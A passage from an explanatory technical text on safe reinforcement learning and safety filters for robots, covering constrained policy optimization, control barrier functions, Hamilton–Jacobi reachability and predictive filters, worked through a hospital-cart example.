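Replacing a constraint by a price could in principle change the answer. For each price $\lambda$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the largest value of $L(\pi,\lambda)$ that any policy can reach. For the cart,

$$D(\lambda)=\max(10-3\lambda,\;6+\lambda),$$

where the first term belongs to the fast route and the second to the slow one. $D(\lambda)$ is never less than the best reward within the limit, since a policy within the limit loses nothing in $L$. Its lowest value is 7, at a price of 1, which equals the reward of the best permitted policy. The difference between these two numbers is the duality gap, and here it is zero. If the cart could not choose at random, the best permitted reward would be 6 while the lowest value of $D$ stayed at 7, leaving a gap of 1.

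In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, under three conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, at least one policy must stay strictly under every limit, and the search must range over all policies, including those that choose actions at random. The last condition matters because it ensures that if two policies achieve certain pairs of reward and cost, some other policy achieves any pair on the straight line between them. The problem therefore behaves like a convex one, even though reward is not a convex function of a network's weights.

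Real networks cannot represent every policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues showed that the remaining gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy, but this condition is hard for some common designs to meet. Many robot policies, for example, output the centre and width of a bell curve and draw the action from it. Such a policy cannot turn left a quarter of the time and right the rest of the time without sometimes steering at the wall between the two directions.

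The theorem also compares two optimal values without showing how to reach them. It assumes that an algorithm can find the best policy for each value of the multiplier, which gradient-based training of a neural network does not ensure. Training in the cart example still oscillates, even though the duality gap is zero.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Lagrangian training respects the limit only once it has converged, if at all. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) so that every policy during training would nearly respect it too. Nobody knows a new policy's expected cost before running it, so CPO predicts that cost from episodes of the current policy.

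The prediction uses *advantages*. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra future reward the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then goes back to following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the same for cost. From the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO moves to the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]$$

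$$\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le\xi,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

In both averages, the states come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. The prediction is inexact because the new policy would visit different states. The last condition limits the error by keeping the two policies similar. Here $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over states, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed. Moving from a 50:50 choice between two actions to 57:43 gives a divergence of about 0.01.

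For a network with thousands of weights, CPO solves an approximate version of the problem in which reward and cost change linearly with the weights. The solution includes a multiplier for the cost, which CPO recomputes at every update instead of carrying over an old value. If the resulting step violates the estimated constraints, CPO shortens it. If the policy is already over the limit and no permitted step can bring it back, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost.

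Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le\xi+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound looks reassuring until one puts numbers in. Take a step size $\delta$ of 0.01 and a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, and assume that $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The permitted excess is then

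$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times0.1}{0.01^2}\approx140 .$$

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$. So with these values the bound permits any policy, including one that spends every step in the unsafe set. With the same $\epsilon$, reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a step size about 20,000 times smaller.

Tangri and Calliess, who extended CPO to constraints on rare large costs, note that their bound also loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the permitted step shrinks. They add that such bounds omit the error from estimating advantages with a finite number of episodes. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that guarantees expected cost stays within the limit, given perfect estimates, but concluded that its steps would be too small to be practical.

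CPO did much better in experiments than its bound guarantees. When training small networks to control a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, it brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. This was partly due to a safety margin. In most tasks, the constraint applied to the cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, so the algorithm could respond to likely violations before they happened.

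### Robust safe gradient flow

Mestres and colleagues made a newer attempt to stay within the limit throughout training, and tried the resulting policies on real robots. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $G(\theta)=J_c(\pi_\theta)-\xi$ the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, negative if it is under. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction $\nabla J_r$ that raises reward fastest. *Robust safe gradient flow* picks the closest direction $z$ that also satisfies a safety condition:

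$$\min_z\;\tfrac12\lVert z-\nabla J_r(\theta)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha\,G(\theta)+\nabla G(\theta)^{\!\top}z+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2\le0 .$$

It then moves the weights to $\theta+hz$, where $h$ is the step size. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. When the expected cost is far below the limit, $G$ is strongly negative, so the condition has slack and training usually proceeds as normal. Close to the limit, the condition rules out directions that would raise the cost too quickly, and above the limit it requires the cost to fall.

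The argument for safety is short. If the gradient of $G$ changes no faster than some constant $L_1$ allows, then

$$G(\theta+hz)\le G(\theta)+h\,\nabla G(\theta)^{\!\top}z+\tfrac{L_1h^2}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2\le(1-\alpha h)\,G(\theta).$$

The second inequality follows from the safety condition whenever $h\le\beta/L_1$. If $\alpha h$ is also below 1, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it, and if a policy starts above the limit, each update reduces its excess cost by at least a fraction $\alpha h$.

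This version needs exact values of the cost and its gradient, but a robot only has estimates from a finite number of episodes. Mestres and colleagues extended the guarantee to this case. With high probability, a policy that starts within the limit never exceeds it by more than a fixed margin. The margin depends on the random error in the estimates and on any systematic bias. An engineer who knows the margin can tighten the limit by that amount.

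#### How many episodes the guarantee needs

For a network with $n$ weights, the guarantee requires at least

$$N=\frac{2\,n\,B^2\ln(4n/\bar\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes per update, where $B$ bounds each component of the gradient estimate from one episode, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated random error and $\bar\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure per update. (A separate requirement for estimating the cost itself is far smaller.) Take a network of 100,000 weights and assume $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\bar\delta=10^{-5}$, which would allow 1,000 updates with 99% confidence. Then

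$$N=\frac{2\times10^5\times\ln(4\times10^{10})}{0.01}\approx490\text{ million}.$$

At ten seconds per episode, a single robot would need about 155 years for one update. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed constants, and with $B=0.01$ an update would take about 49,000 episodes. Even that is far more data than the humanoid's training for squatting used per update, which was 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, or about 200 full episodes' worth.

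The constants in the humanoid experiments weaken the guarantee further. The permitted margin includes a term of at least $\varepsilon^2/(2\alpha\beta)$, and Mestres and colleagues used $\alpha=2\times10^{-5}$ and $\beta=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this term alone is 250, but the total cost cannot exceed 100 at their discount of 0.99, so, as with CPO, any behaviour satisfies the bound. The drone's larger $\alpha$ of 0.1 reduces the term to a much more useful 0.05, provided there are enough episodes.

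Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments use fewer episodes than required and do not meet the condition on step size. They also have no tight estimate of the bias from standard shortcuts, such as using a second neural network to predict future costs.

#### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

The experiments built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. At each update, PPO computes new weights. The training program keeps them if they satisfy the safety condition and otherwise computes a safer step.

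The Unitree G1 humanoid learned three skills in simulation. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, lean no more than about 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards, and keep its centre of pressure within its footprint. While squatting, it had to keep its base above 0.4 metres. While crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres. Policies trained with ordinary PPO broke the height limits in squatting and crawling, while the constrained policies learned both movements and stayed within the limits. For walking, the constrained policy had far fewer violations than the PPO policy and eventually reached a similar reward.

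On the squatting task, robust safe gradient flow was safer than two older methods, CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. It performed better than CPO and nearly the same as the PPO variant.

A small Crazyflie drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds while avoiding obstacles, some of which flew towards it. The drone trained using ordinary PPO with safety penalties sacrificed safety for reward, and raising the penalties made training unstable. The drone trained with constraints had a low rate of violations throughout training.

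Both robots then ran their policies on real hardware with no further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed within its arena. These demonstrations show that the policies can transfer from simulation to real robots, but the violation rates that Mestres and colleagues plot come from training in simulation, so they do not measure how often the real robots would break a limit.

### Comparing methods on shared tasks

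CPO's original results did not fully hold up on a broader set of tasks. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. They found that plain Lagrangian methods kept to the cost limit more reliably than CPO, whose approximations let its cost exceed the limit. Achiam was also the lead author of CPO, which made the finding somewhat more credible. It helped make Lagrangian training, which is simpler and needs less computation, the usual baseline.

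A successor, Safety Gymnasium, appeared in 2023. Belouadah and colleagues used nine of its tasks to compare twelve methods, with five training runs per task and a cost limit of 25. In the four navigation tasks, CPO finished with average costs of 25.0, 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded the limit in four of the nine tasks, mostly by less than 2 but once by 5.5. Belouadah and colleagues' surcharge method stayed under the limit in all nine tasks, and in the navigation tasks it earned more reward than any other method that met the limit. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, FOCOPS also met the limit and earned 43% more reward than the surcharge method.

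Smoothing changes in the multiplier does not by itself produce a good policy. One of the twelve methods adjusts its multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the size, history and trend of an error. In one navigation task, this method kept the car within the limit, but its reward was about 6, compared with 27 for the best method that also stayed within the limit.

Meeting the cost limit in these benchmarks is a modest achievement, because a limit of 25 lets a robot enter hazards in every episode. An episode in the navigation tasks lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in a hazard normally costs 1. The benchmarks compare how well algorithms hold the cost at a chosen value. An algorithm that does this well at 25 may still have difficulty at 0.01, because most batches of episodes then contain no violation to learn from.

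### Constrained training of vision-language-action models

The methods above mostly train small networks that receive positions and velocities. A VLA is far larger, receives camera images and is usually trained first by imitation. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a CMDP to such a model, with a separate limit for each kind of safety cost.

Most of the work is preparing the costs. Li and colleagues describe a process in which developers first write conditions that define unsafe events. The developers then search for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, because a constraint has no effect on training if the robot never comes near breaking it. The violations supply the costs for constrained reinforcement learning, and the developers finish by running tests across a range of scenarios.

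In simulated tasks where a robot moves about and handles objects, *SafeVLA* reported 83.58% lower violation costs and a 3.85% gain in task performance. The cost reduction does not show how many episodes still contain a violation. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), Lagrangian training of VLAs often leaves some violations in place or makes the robot overcautious.

#### Training inside a predicted video

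Constrained reinforcement learning needs many attempts, including unsafe ones, and a real arm that hits things while learning can break them or itself. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead runs these attempts in a world model, a network that predicts the camera images that would follow from a series of actions. The world model is an existing video generator, adapted using 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of four tasks. Half of those attempts included a collision.

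From one starting image and instruction, the VLA proposes 16 action sequences, and the world model generates a video of each. One classifier estimates from the predicted images how well the task is going, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision isn't averaged out by hundreds of harmless steps.

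The algorithm then compares the 16 attempts with one another. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, does the same for the costs, and combines the results:

$$\hat A_i=\hat A_i^{\,r}-\lambda\,\hat A_i^{\,c},\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+0.05\,(\bar c-0.2)\big).$$

Training makes actions with a high $\hat A_i$ more likely. Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of the group and 0.2 is the limit. Because of the rescaling, the cost term only ranks attempts within a group, so a group in which every attempt is dangerous can look much like one in which every attempt is nearly safe. Only the Lagrange multiplier reflects the overall level of danger.

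The Lagrange multiplier has little time to adjust. It can fall by at most 0.01 per update, and training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so a multiplier that starts at 0.6 needs at least 40 updates to reach 0.2. On one test task, 58% of attempts succeeded without a collision when the multiplier started at 0.2, compared with 38% when it started at 0.1 and 26% when it started at 0.6. The developers therefore still had to choose a good penalty, which Lagrangian training is meant to make unnecessary.

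*SafeDojo* compared several methods on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects past obstacles. All the methods started from the same VLA, trained on collision-free demonstrations. The table covers the 16 tasks with obstacles close to the target object, and each collision-free rate is an average over those tasks.

| Method | Task success | No collision | Both |
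|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% |
| Imitation with a run-time safety filter | 32.4% | 81.5% | 28.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on reward alone | 54.1% | 61.4% | 39.9% |
| *SafeVLA* | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% |

Constrained training improved on imitation on every measure. *SafeDojo*'s lead over *SafeVLA* in safe successes comes almost entirely from completing more tasks, since the two methods avoided collisions about equally often. Robots trained with either method still hit something in more than a quarter of attempts. On a second set of layouts, with obstacles in places the policies had not trained on, the two methods had nearly identical rates of safe success (49.6% and 49.5%), and *SafeVLA* had slightly fewer collisions.

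At the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, well under the limit of 0.2. This figure measures predicted contacts in predicted videos, and the developers caution that it does not establish that the policy meets the original limit on expected cost when deployed.

*SafeDojo* had a clearer advantage in tests on real Franka arms. Each method attempted five tasks ten times each, with a box in the way. *SafeDojo* completed 38 of the 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box, while *SafeVLA* completed 20, 18 of them without contact. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no safety constraint, completed 33, 11 of them without contact. Ten attempts per task is few, and the test does not distinguish a light brush against the box from a hard blow. Even so, the comparison with WoVR is good evidence that including a cost in training changes how a real arm moves.

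## Keeping the robot in states from which harm can be avoided

Constrained training makes a robot's behaviour safer on average, whereas a safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it. The filter has to account for more than the action's immediate result, because an accident usually becomes unavoidable some time before it happens.

### Failure, unavoidable failure and safe sets

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that meeting a constraint now does not ensure that a robot can go on meeting it. When the hospital cart is moving at 2 m/s with a person 1.5 metres ahead, it still meets the constraint $d\ge0$. But its stopping distance is 2 metres, so even under full braking it will hit the person one second later at 1 m/s.

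Engineers therefore distinguish three sets of states:

- The *unsafe set* contains the failures themselves. For the cart, this is $d<0$.
- The *backward reachable tube* contains every state from which, in the words of *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), the robot would "inevitably" fail despite its best efforts. For a cart driving forwards, this is $d<v^2/2$, which includes the unsafe set.
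- An *invariant safe set* contains no failures, and in each of its states the robot has an action that keeps it in the set. The largest one for the cart is $d\ge v^2/2$.

The cart also has many smaller invariant safe sets. One contains every state in which the cart is parked at a distance from the person, since a parked cart can stay parked. A cart rolling slowly down an empty corridor is safe but outside that set. Engineers often use a set smaller than the largest one because it is easier to compute, but this prevents the robot from taking some harmless actions.

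Whether the robot avoids failure also depends on its policy. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) distinguish the states that some policy could keep safe from the states that a given policy does keep safe. A cart moving at 2 m/s towards a person 5 metres away is well inside the largest safe set, but if it is badly trained and brakes only when the person is 1 metre away, it will hit them at about 1.4 m/s.

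### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* turns a safe set into a test of individual actions. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative in the safe set and negative outside it, so its value works like a reserve of safety. The test lets the reserve shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. In continuous time, an action $u$ passes if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),$$

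where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. At the edge of the set $h$ is zero, so it may not fall any further. A robot that always obeys the test keeps $h$ above $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it. The function only qualifies as a control barrier function if the robot has an action that passes in every state of the set.

Digital controllers issue commands at intervals, so they use a version with a decay factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1:

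$$h(x_{k+1})\ge\rho\,h(x_k).$$

Take a simpler cart whose speed the policy commands directly. It gets a new command every 0.1 seconds and must stay 0.5 metres from the person, so $h=d-0.5$. With a decay factor of 0.9, the test becomes

$$h_k-0.1\,v_k\ge0.9\,h_k\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v_k\le h_k .$$

The cart's speed limit in metres per second equals the remaining margin in metres. With 2 metres of margin the cart may drive at up to 2 m/s, and with 0.3 metres at up to 0.3 m/s. If it starts 2 metres from the line and always drives at the limit, 0.70 metres of margin remain after one second and 0.24 metres after two. If somebody pushes the cart 0.2 metres over the line, the limit becomes −0.2 m/s, so the cart has to back away at 0.2 m/s or faster.

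A smaller decay factor makes the speed limit less conservative. With $\rho=0.5$ the limit becomes $v\le5h$, so the cart can stay at full speed until only 0.4 metres of margin remain. This saves time but requires much harder braking.

The decay factor of 0.9 corresponds to $\alpha=1$ in the continuous test, since $\rho=1-\alpha\Delta$ for a control period $\Delta$. Both tests give the same speed limit for this cart, but in general a robot that applies the continuous test only at intervals can stray slightly outside the safe set. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) bounded this error for robots whose velocity the policy commands directly, and showed that it approaches zero as the interval shrinks. They consider intervals of 0.01 seconds or less short enough in practice.

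### The safety filter

At each step, a safety filter takes the action $u_\pi$ that the policy proposes and solves

$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(f(x,u))\ge\rho\,h(x).$$

This is a small constraint satisfaction problem with a preference added. Any action that passes the test would keep the robot in the safe set, and the filter picks the one nearest to the policy's proposal. If the proposal passes, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter does not depend on how the policy works, so engineers can use the same filter with a hand-written controller or a very large neural network.

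In continuous time, the test is usually linear in the action and has the form $a^{\top}u\ge b$. With a single test of this kind, the filter needs no search. When the proposal fails, the nearest permitted action is

$$u=u_\pi+\frac{b-a^{\top}u_\pi}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a .$$

Suppose the cart can also move sideways. It has 0.5 metres of margin to a person straight ahead, $\alpha$ is 1, and the policy proposes 1.2 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s to the left. Here $a$ is a vector of length one pointing away from the person and $b=-0.5$. The formula cuts the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the cart begins to steer around the person.

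### Computing the safe set by reachability

One line of algebra gives the cart's safe set, but a drone in gusty wind has no such formula. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set from the drone's dynamics by working backwards from failure states.

The calculation begins with a function $\ell(x)$ that measures how far a state is from failure and is negative in the unsafe set. For the cart, $\ell=d$. The *value function* $V$ is the smallest value of $\ell$ that the robot will reach if it acts as well as possible from now on. If nothing disturbs the cart, $V=d-v^2/2$, which is the gap that full braking would leave. At 2 m/s, $V$ is 1 metre when $d$ is 3 metres and −0.5 metres when $d$ is 1.5 metres. The backward reachable tube is the set of states where $V$ is negative.

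With a disturbance $w$, such as wind, the computer starts from $V_K=\ell$ at the final step $K$ and repeats

$$V_k(x)=\min\Big(\ell(x),\;\max_u\min_w V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big).$$

The inner part finds the best action against the worst disturbance within stated bounds. The outer minimum keeps the present margin if it is smaller than any later one. At the final step, only states that are already failures have a negative value. One step earlier, states that lead to failure within one step also have a negative value, and the set keeps growing in this way at each earlier step. The cart needs two seconds to stop from full speed, so with steps of 0.1 seconds its tube stops growing after 20 rounds.

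The result is close to the largest possible safe set, and a filter can use $V$ as its barrier function. However, computing $V$ can take too much computation, because the standard method stores it on a grid over all states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the cart's two variables, a trillion for six variables, and $10^{26}$ for the 13 variables of one common drone model. According to *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), grids typically work for fewer than six variables.

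Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, replaced the grid with neural networks. They trained the networks backwards in time over short windows, freezing each window before moving to the preceding one. In the systems they studied, the safest command is nearly always an extreme one, such as full braking, so they found it by comparing $V$ at the highest and lowest setting of each command.

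On a benchmark with 80 state variables and a known exact answer, the method labelled about 2% of the unsafe states as safe. No grid could handle a problem of that size, but because of these errors the learned set does not guarantee safety. In a second test, a simulated drone with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate. It succeeded from 4.8% of random starting states, compared with 2.1% for the best of the other methods. Feng and colleagues attribute the low rates mostly to the starting states, since in most of them gravity would make the drone break its vertical speed limit whatever it did.

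They also tested a learned filter on a small radio-controlled car whose controller only tried to follow the racing line at full speed. The car crashed three times in the first lap without the filter, but with it completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, averaging 1.07 m/s. External motion-capture cameras supplied the car's position because its own sensor was too slow at higher speeds.

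### Predictive filters

A *predictive safety filter* avoids computing a large safe set in advance. Instead, it looks for a backup plan at every step. Starting from the current state $x_0$, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\lVert u_0-u_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad c(x_i,u_i)\le0,\quad x_T\in\mathcal S_f .$$

The plan covers $T$ steps, meets the constraints throughout and ends in $\mathcal S_f$, a small invariant safe set that is easy to describe. For the cart, $\mathcal S_f$ could be the parked states. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan, then plans again.

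Suppose the accelerating cart is moving at 2 m/s, 2.1 metres from a person, and the policy proposes to hold that speed for another 0.1 seconds. The gap would shrink to 1.9 metres, but the cart needs 2 metres to stop, so no backup plan can start with that action. The mildest backup plan that works starts by braking at about 0.49 m/s², so the filter applies that braking.

If the model is exact and the filter finds a plan once, it can find one at every later step by keeping the rest of the old plan and extending it with an action that stays in $\mathcal S_f$. The planning horizon must be long enough for the robot to reach $\mathcal S_f$ in the first place. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a horizon of 10 steps, a cart that must end its plan parked has no valid plan at any speed above 1 m/s.

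This filter solves its planning problem while the robot is running. The problem is easy for linear dynamics and simple constraints, but for most robots it is a nonlinear problem with $T$ stages that a computer must solve within one control period. *Model predictive shielding* needs less computation because it simulates only one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, after the proposed action. It switches to that policy if the simulated outcome is unsafe.

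### Learning on the constraint manifold

All these filters correct an action after the policy has chosen it. Another approach changes what the policy's outputs mean, so that every output is safe. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the best-known version of this approach, ATACOM.

ATACOM writes each constraint as $k(s)\le0$ and adds a slack variable $\mu\ge0$ to turn it into an equation, $k(s)+\mu=0$. For the cart with direct speed control, $k=0.5-d$, so $\mu$ is the remaining margin. The pairs of state and slack that solve the equation form a surface called the *constraint manifold*. The policy's output selects a direction along this surface. Moving this way preserves the equation, so the robot can break the constraint only if $\mu$ becomes negative. To prevent that, ATACOM makes $\mu$ change more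 slowly as it approaches zero, at a rate proportional to $g=e^{\beta\mu}-1$.

For the cart, this works out as a volume control on the policy's output $u$:

$$v=\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}\;u .$$

With $\beta=1$, the cart drives at 99% of the requested speed when it has 2 metres of margin, drives at 10% when it has 0.1 metres, and stops at the line. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the policy, because the policy may output any value.

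But the formula also slows the cart when it backs away. With 0.1 metres of margin, the cart retreats at 10% of the requested speed, so it stays near the person for longer. Magliano and colleagues therefore apply the scaling only to actions that move the robot towards a constraint. In simulations of a robot arm playing air hockey and of drone flight, the robots learned faster with this change, and violations were close to zero with or without it. Some small violations still occurred when the arm moved at high speed, because the model left out the arm's motor torques and low-level controller.

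### What an engineer has to supply

| Method | Needed in advance | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | Dynamics and a valid barrier function | A one-step problem at every step |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Dynamics, the unsafe set and bounds on disturbances | Before use, growing exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Predictive filter | Dynamics, constraints and a small safe set to end in | A multi-step plan at every step |
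| Constraint manifold | Dynamics that are linear in the action, constraints and their derivatives | Matrix arithmetic at every step |

Every method in the table needs a usable reading of the state. The barrier-function filter and the constraint manifold also need a constraint that already accounts for what the robot can do. A limit on the gap alone is enough for a cart with direct speed control, but not for one that needs 2 metres to stop. Reachability and predictive filters compute the stopping distance themselves. Engineers who cannot write down a suitable function can train a network to supply one, but they must then show that the learned function is valid.

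### Limited actuators

In the model with direct speed control, the cart's speed can change instantly. At 2 metres of margin, the filter slows the cart from 2 m/s to 1.8 m/s within 0.1 seconds, which is twice the braking the real cart can manage. Even though the filter follows its formula correctly, a real cart braking as hard as it can would end up as much as 0.2 metres over the line, still 0.3 metres from the person. With a decay factor of 0.5, it would hit the person at roughly 1.5 m/s.

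The remedy is to include the braking distance in the barrier function:

$$h=d-0.5-\tfrac{v^2}{2},\qquad \dot h=-v\,(1+a).$$

The test is then $v(1+a)\le\alpha h$. Full braking, $a=-1$, always passes while the cart is in the safe set, so the filter never requires harder braking than the cart is capable of. At 1 m/s and 1.5 metres from the person, with $\alpha=1$, the cart must brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder.

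It is harder to tell whether a permitted action exists when a robot has many motors. Standard solvers work by repeated approximation and may not finish in time. If one fails, the engineer cannot tell whether the problem had a solution. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) removes this ambiguity for filters with one linear safety test and a separate limit on each motor. It gives an exact check for whether any permitted action exists, and a procedure that finds the nearest one after checking at most two breakpoints per motor, or 24 for a robot with 12 motors.

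A robot also needs something to do when the filter finds no certified action. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) stops searching after a fixed number of steps and hands control to a fallback policy trained separately to optimise only safety.

### Model error

A filter can only keep the cart safe if its dynamics model is accurate enough. On the wet floor, where the cart brakes at only 0.8 m/s², the term $v^2/2$ underestimates the braking distance, so the cart can leave its safe set even though every action passed the test. A robust filter assumes the worst case from the start and uses $v^2/1.6$, which makes the cart start braking from top speed half a metre earlier, even on dry floors. Reachability methods handle such model errors by including a worst-case disturbance in the recursion, and predictive filters handle them by tightening the constraints on the plan.

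Worst-case bounds can be far too cautious, because they allow the disturbance to stay at its maximum forever. For example, if an engineer assumes that the person may walk towards the cart at up to 1 m/s, the person can eventually walk into even a parked cart, so no state counts as safe and the filter is useless.

*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead assumes a limit on the total disturbance. It scores each state by the smallest total disturbance that could cause failure while the robot follows a fixed fallback policy. If the cart's fallback is full braking and the disturbance is the distance that the person unexpectedly steps forward, the score is $d-v^2/2$. To withstand half a metre of stepping, a cart moving at 2 m/s must start braking 2.5 metres from the person. The guarantee holds for any disturbance whose total stays within the limit, including a short lunge that would exceed a modest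 speed bound.

So and colleagues tested the idea on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which walked between waypoints while a small drone kept turning unexpectedly towards it. In training, the drone had been modelled as flying straight. Of the filters tested, LEAP had the highest safety rate and left the robot closest to its last waypoint after 30 seconds. However, the filter used a learned estimate of the effort, and So and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not automatically extend to it.

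No bound covers every case, so a filter should also help the robot recover when something unexpected happens. A standard predictive filter fails in a state from which no valid plan exists. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) uses an extended version that steers the robot back to the safe set from a wider region around it.

### Constraints that conflict

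Two barrier functions can each be valid and still leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose the cart with direct speed control has 0.2 metres of margin to a person ahead, while a heavy trolley rolls towards it from behind at 1 m/s with 0.3 metres of margin. The front barrier requires $v\le0.2$. The rear barrier requires

$$0.3+0.1\,(v-1)\ge0.9\times0.3\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v\ge0.7 .$$

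No speed satisfies both. Either barrier would be easy to respect alone, by slowing down for the person or speeding up for the trolley.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) studies this kind of conflict, in which several barriers limit the same command from different sides. For robots with linear dynamics, it derives exact conditions under which a permitted action exists, which an engineer can use to choose decay rates that ensure there is one. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) treats nonlinear robots that must keep certain quantities between fixed upper and lower limits, and constructs barriers that are compatible from the start. The constraint manifold has a similar restriction, in that the robot generally cannot be at the edge of more constraints at once than it has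 independent commands.

Merging all the barriers into one function makes the filter faster but does not resolve a conflict between them. When the conflict is unavoidable, the usual remedy is to soften the constraints. The filter may then exceed each limit by some amount $\varepsilon$, with a penalty of $\lambda_1\varepsilon+\lambda_2\varepsilon^2$. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, in convex problems a large enough $\lambda_1$ ensures that the filter exceeds a limit only when it cannot meet them all.

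The penalties for violating each barrier then determine who gets hurt. If the two barriers have equal penalties and the quadratic term dominates, the cart drives at about 0.45 m/s and breaks both limits. An engineer who would rather have the trolley hit the cart than the cart hit the person has to set a much higher penalty on the front barrier.

### Unwanted resting points

A filter can keep a robot safe but also stop it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a person stands in a wide corridor, directly between the cart and its destination. The policy proposes to drive straight ahead. The filter removes any motion towards the person, which here is all of the proposed motion, so the cart slows to a halt and stays there.

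Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, distinguish two kinds of resting point. At an unstable one, a small sideways nudge sends the robot around the obstacle, so it rarely stays for long. A stable one attracts the robot from a whole region of starting positions. If a simple controller pulls the robot towards its goal in proportion to the distance, and one round obstacle is in the way, at least one resting point is unavoidable. The best case is a single, unstable resting point.

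Whether a resting point is stable depends on both the controller and the filter. Chen and colleagues therefore tune both by simulating many journeys and adjusting the controller's pull towards the goal, the barrier's permitted rate of decrease, and how heavily the filter weighs changes in each direction of motion. They use robust safe gradient flow for the updates so that, at every stage of tuning, the controller would still reach the goal without the filter.

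They tested the method on three simulated problems with a point moving in a plane:

- Inside a disc-shaped safe area, the original design had two unwanted resting points, one of them stable. After tuning, none appeared.
- With one round obstacle, the original design had a stable resting point. Only an unstable one seemed to remain after tuning.
- With five elliptical obstacles and outer walls, the original design had three stable resting points and one unstable one. The tuned design still had resting points, but all of them were unstable.

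In all three problems, every simulated trajectory shown with the tuned design reached the goal without leaving the safe set. These results are good, but they come from the simplest setting that shows the effect, a massless point with linear controllers. They do not establish that the same tuning would work for a humanoid with a neural-network policy.

### Training with a filter, then removing it

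A policy trained without the filter need not learn to propose safe actions. It may repeatedly steer the robot towards an obstacle, so that the filter has to correct it each time. *CBF-RL* includes the filter in the training simulator so that the policy can adapt to it, then removes the filter before deployment.

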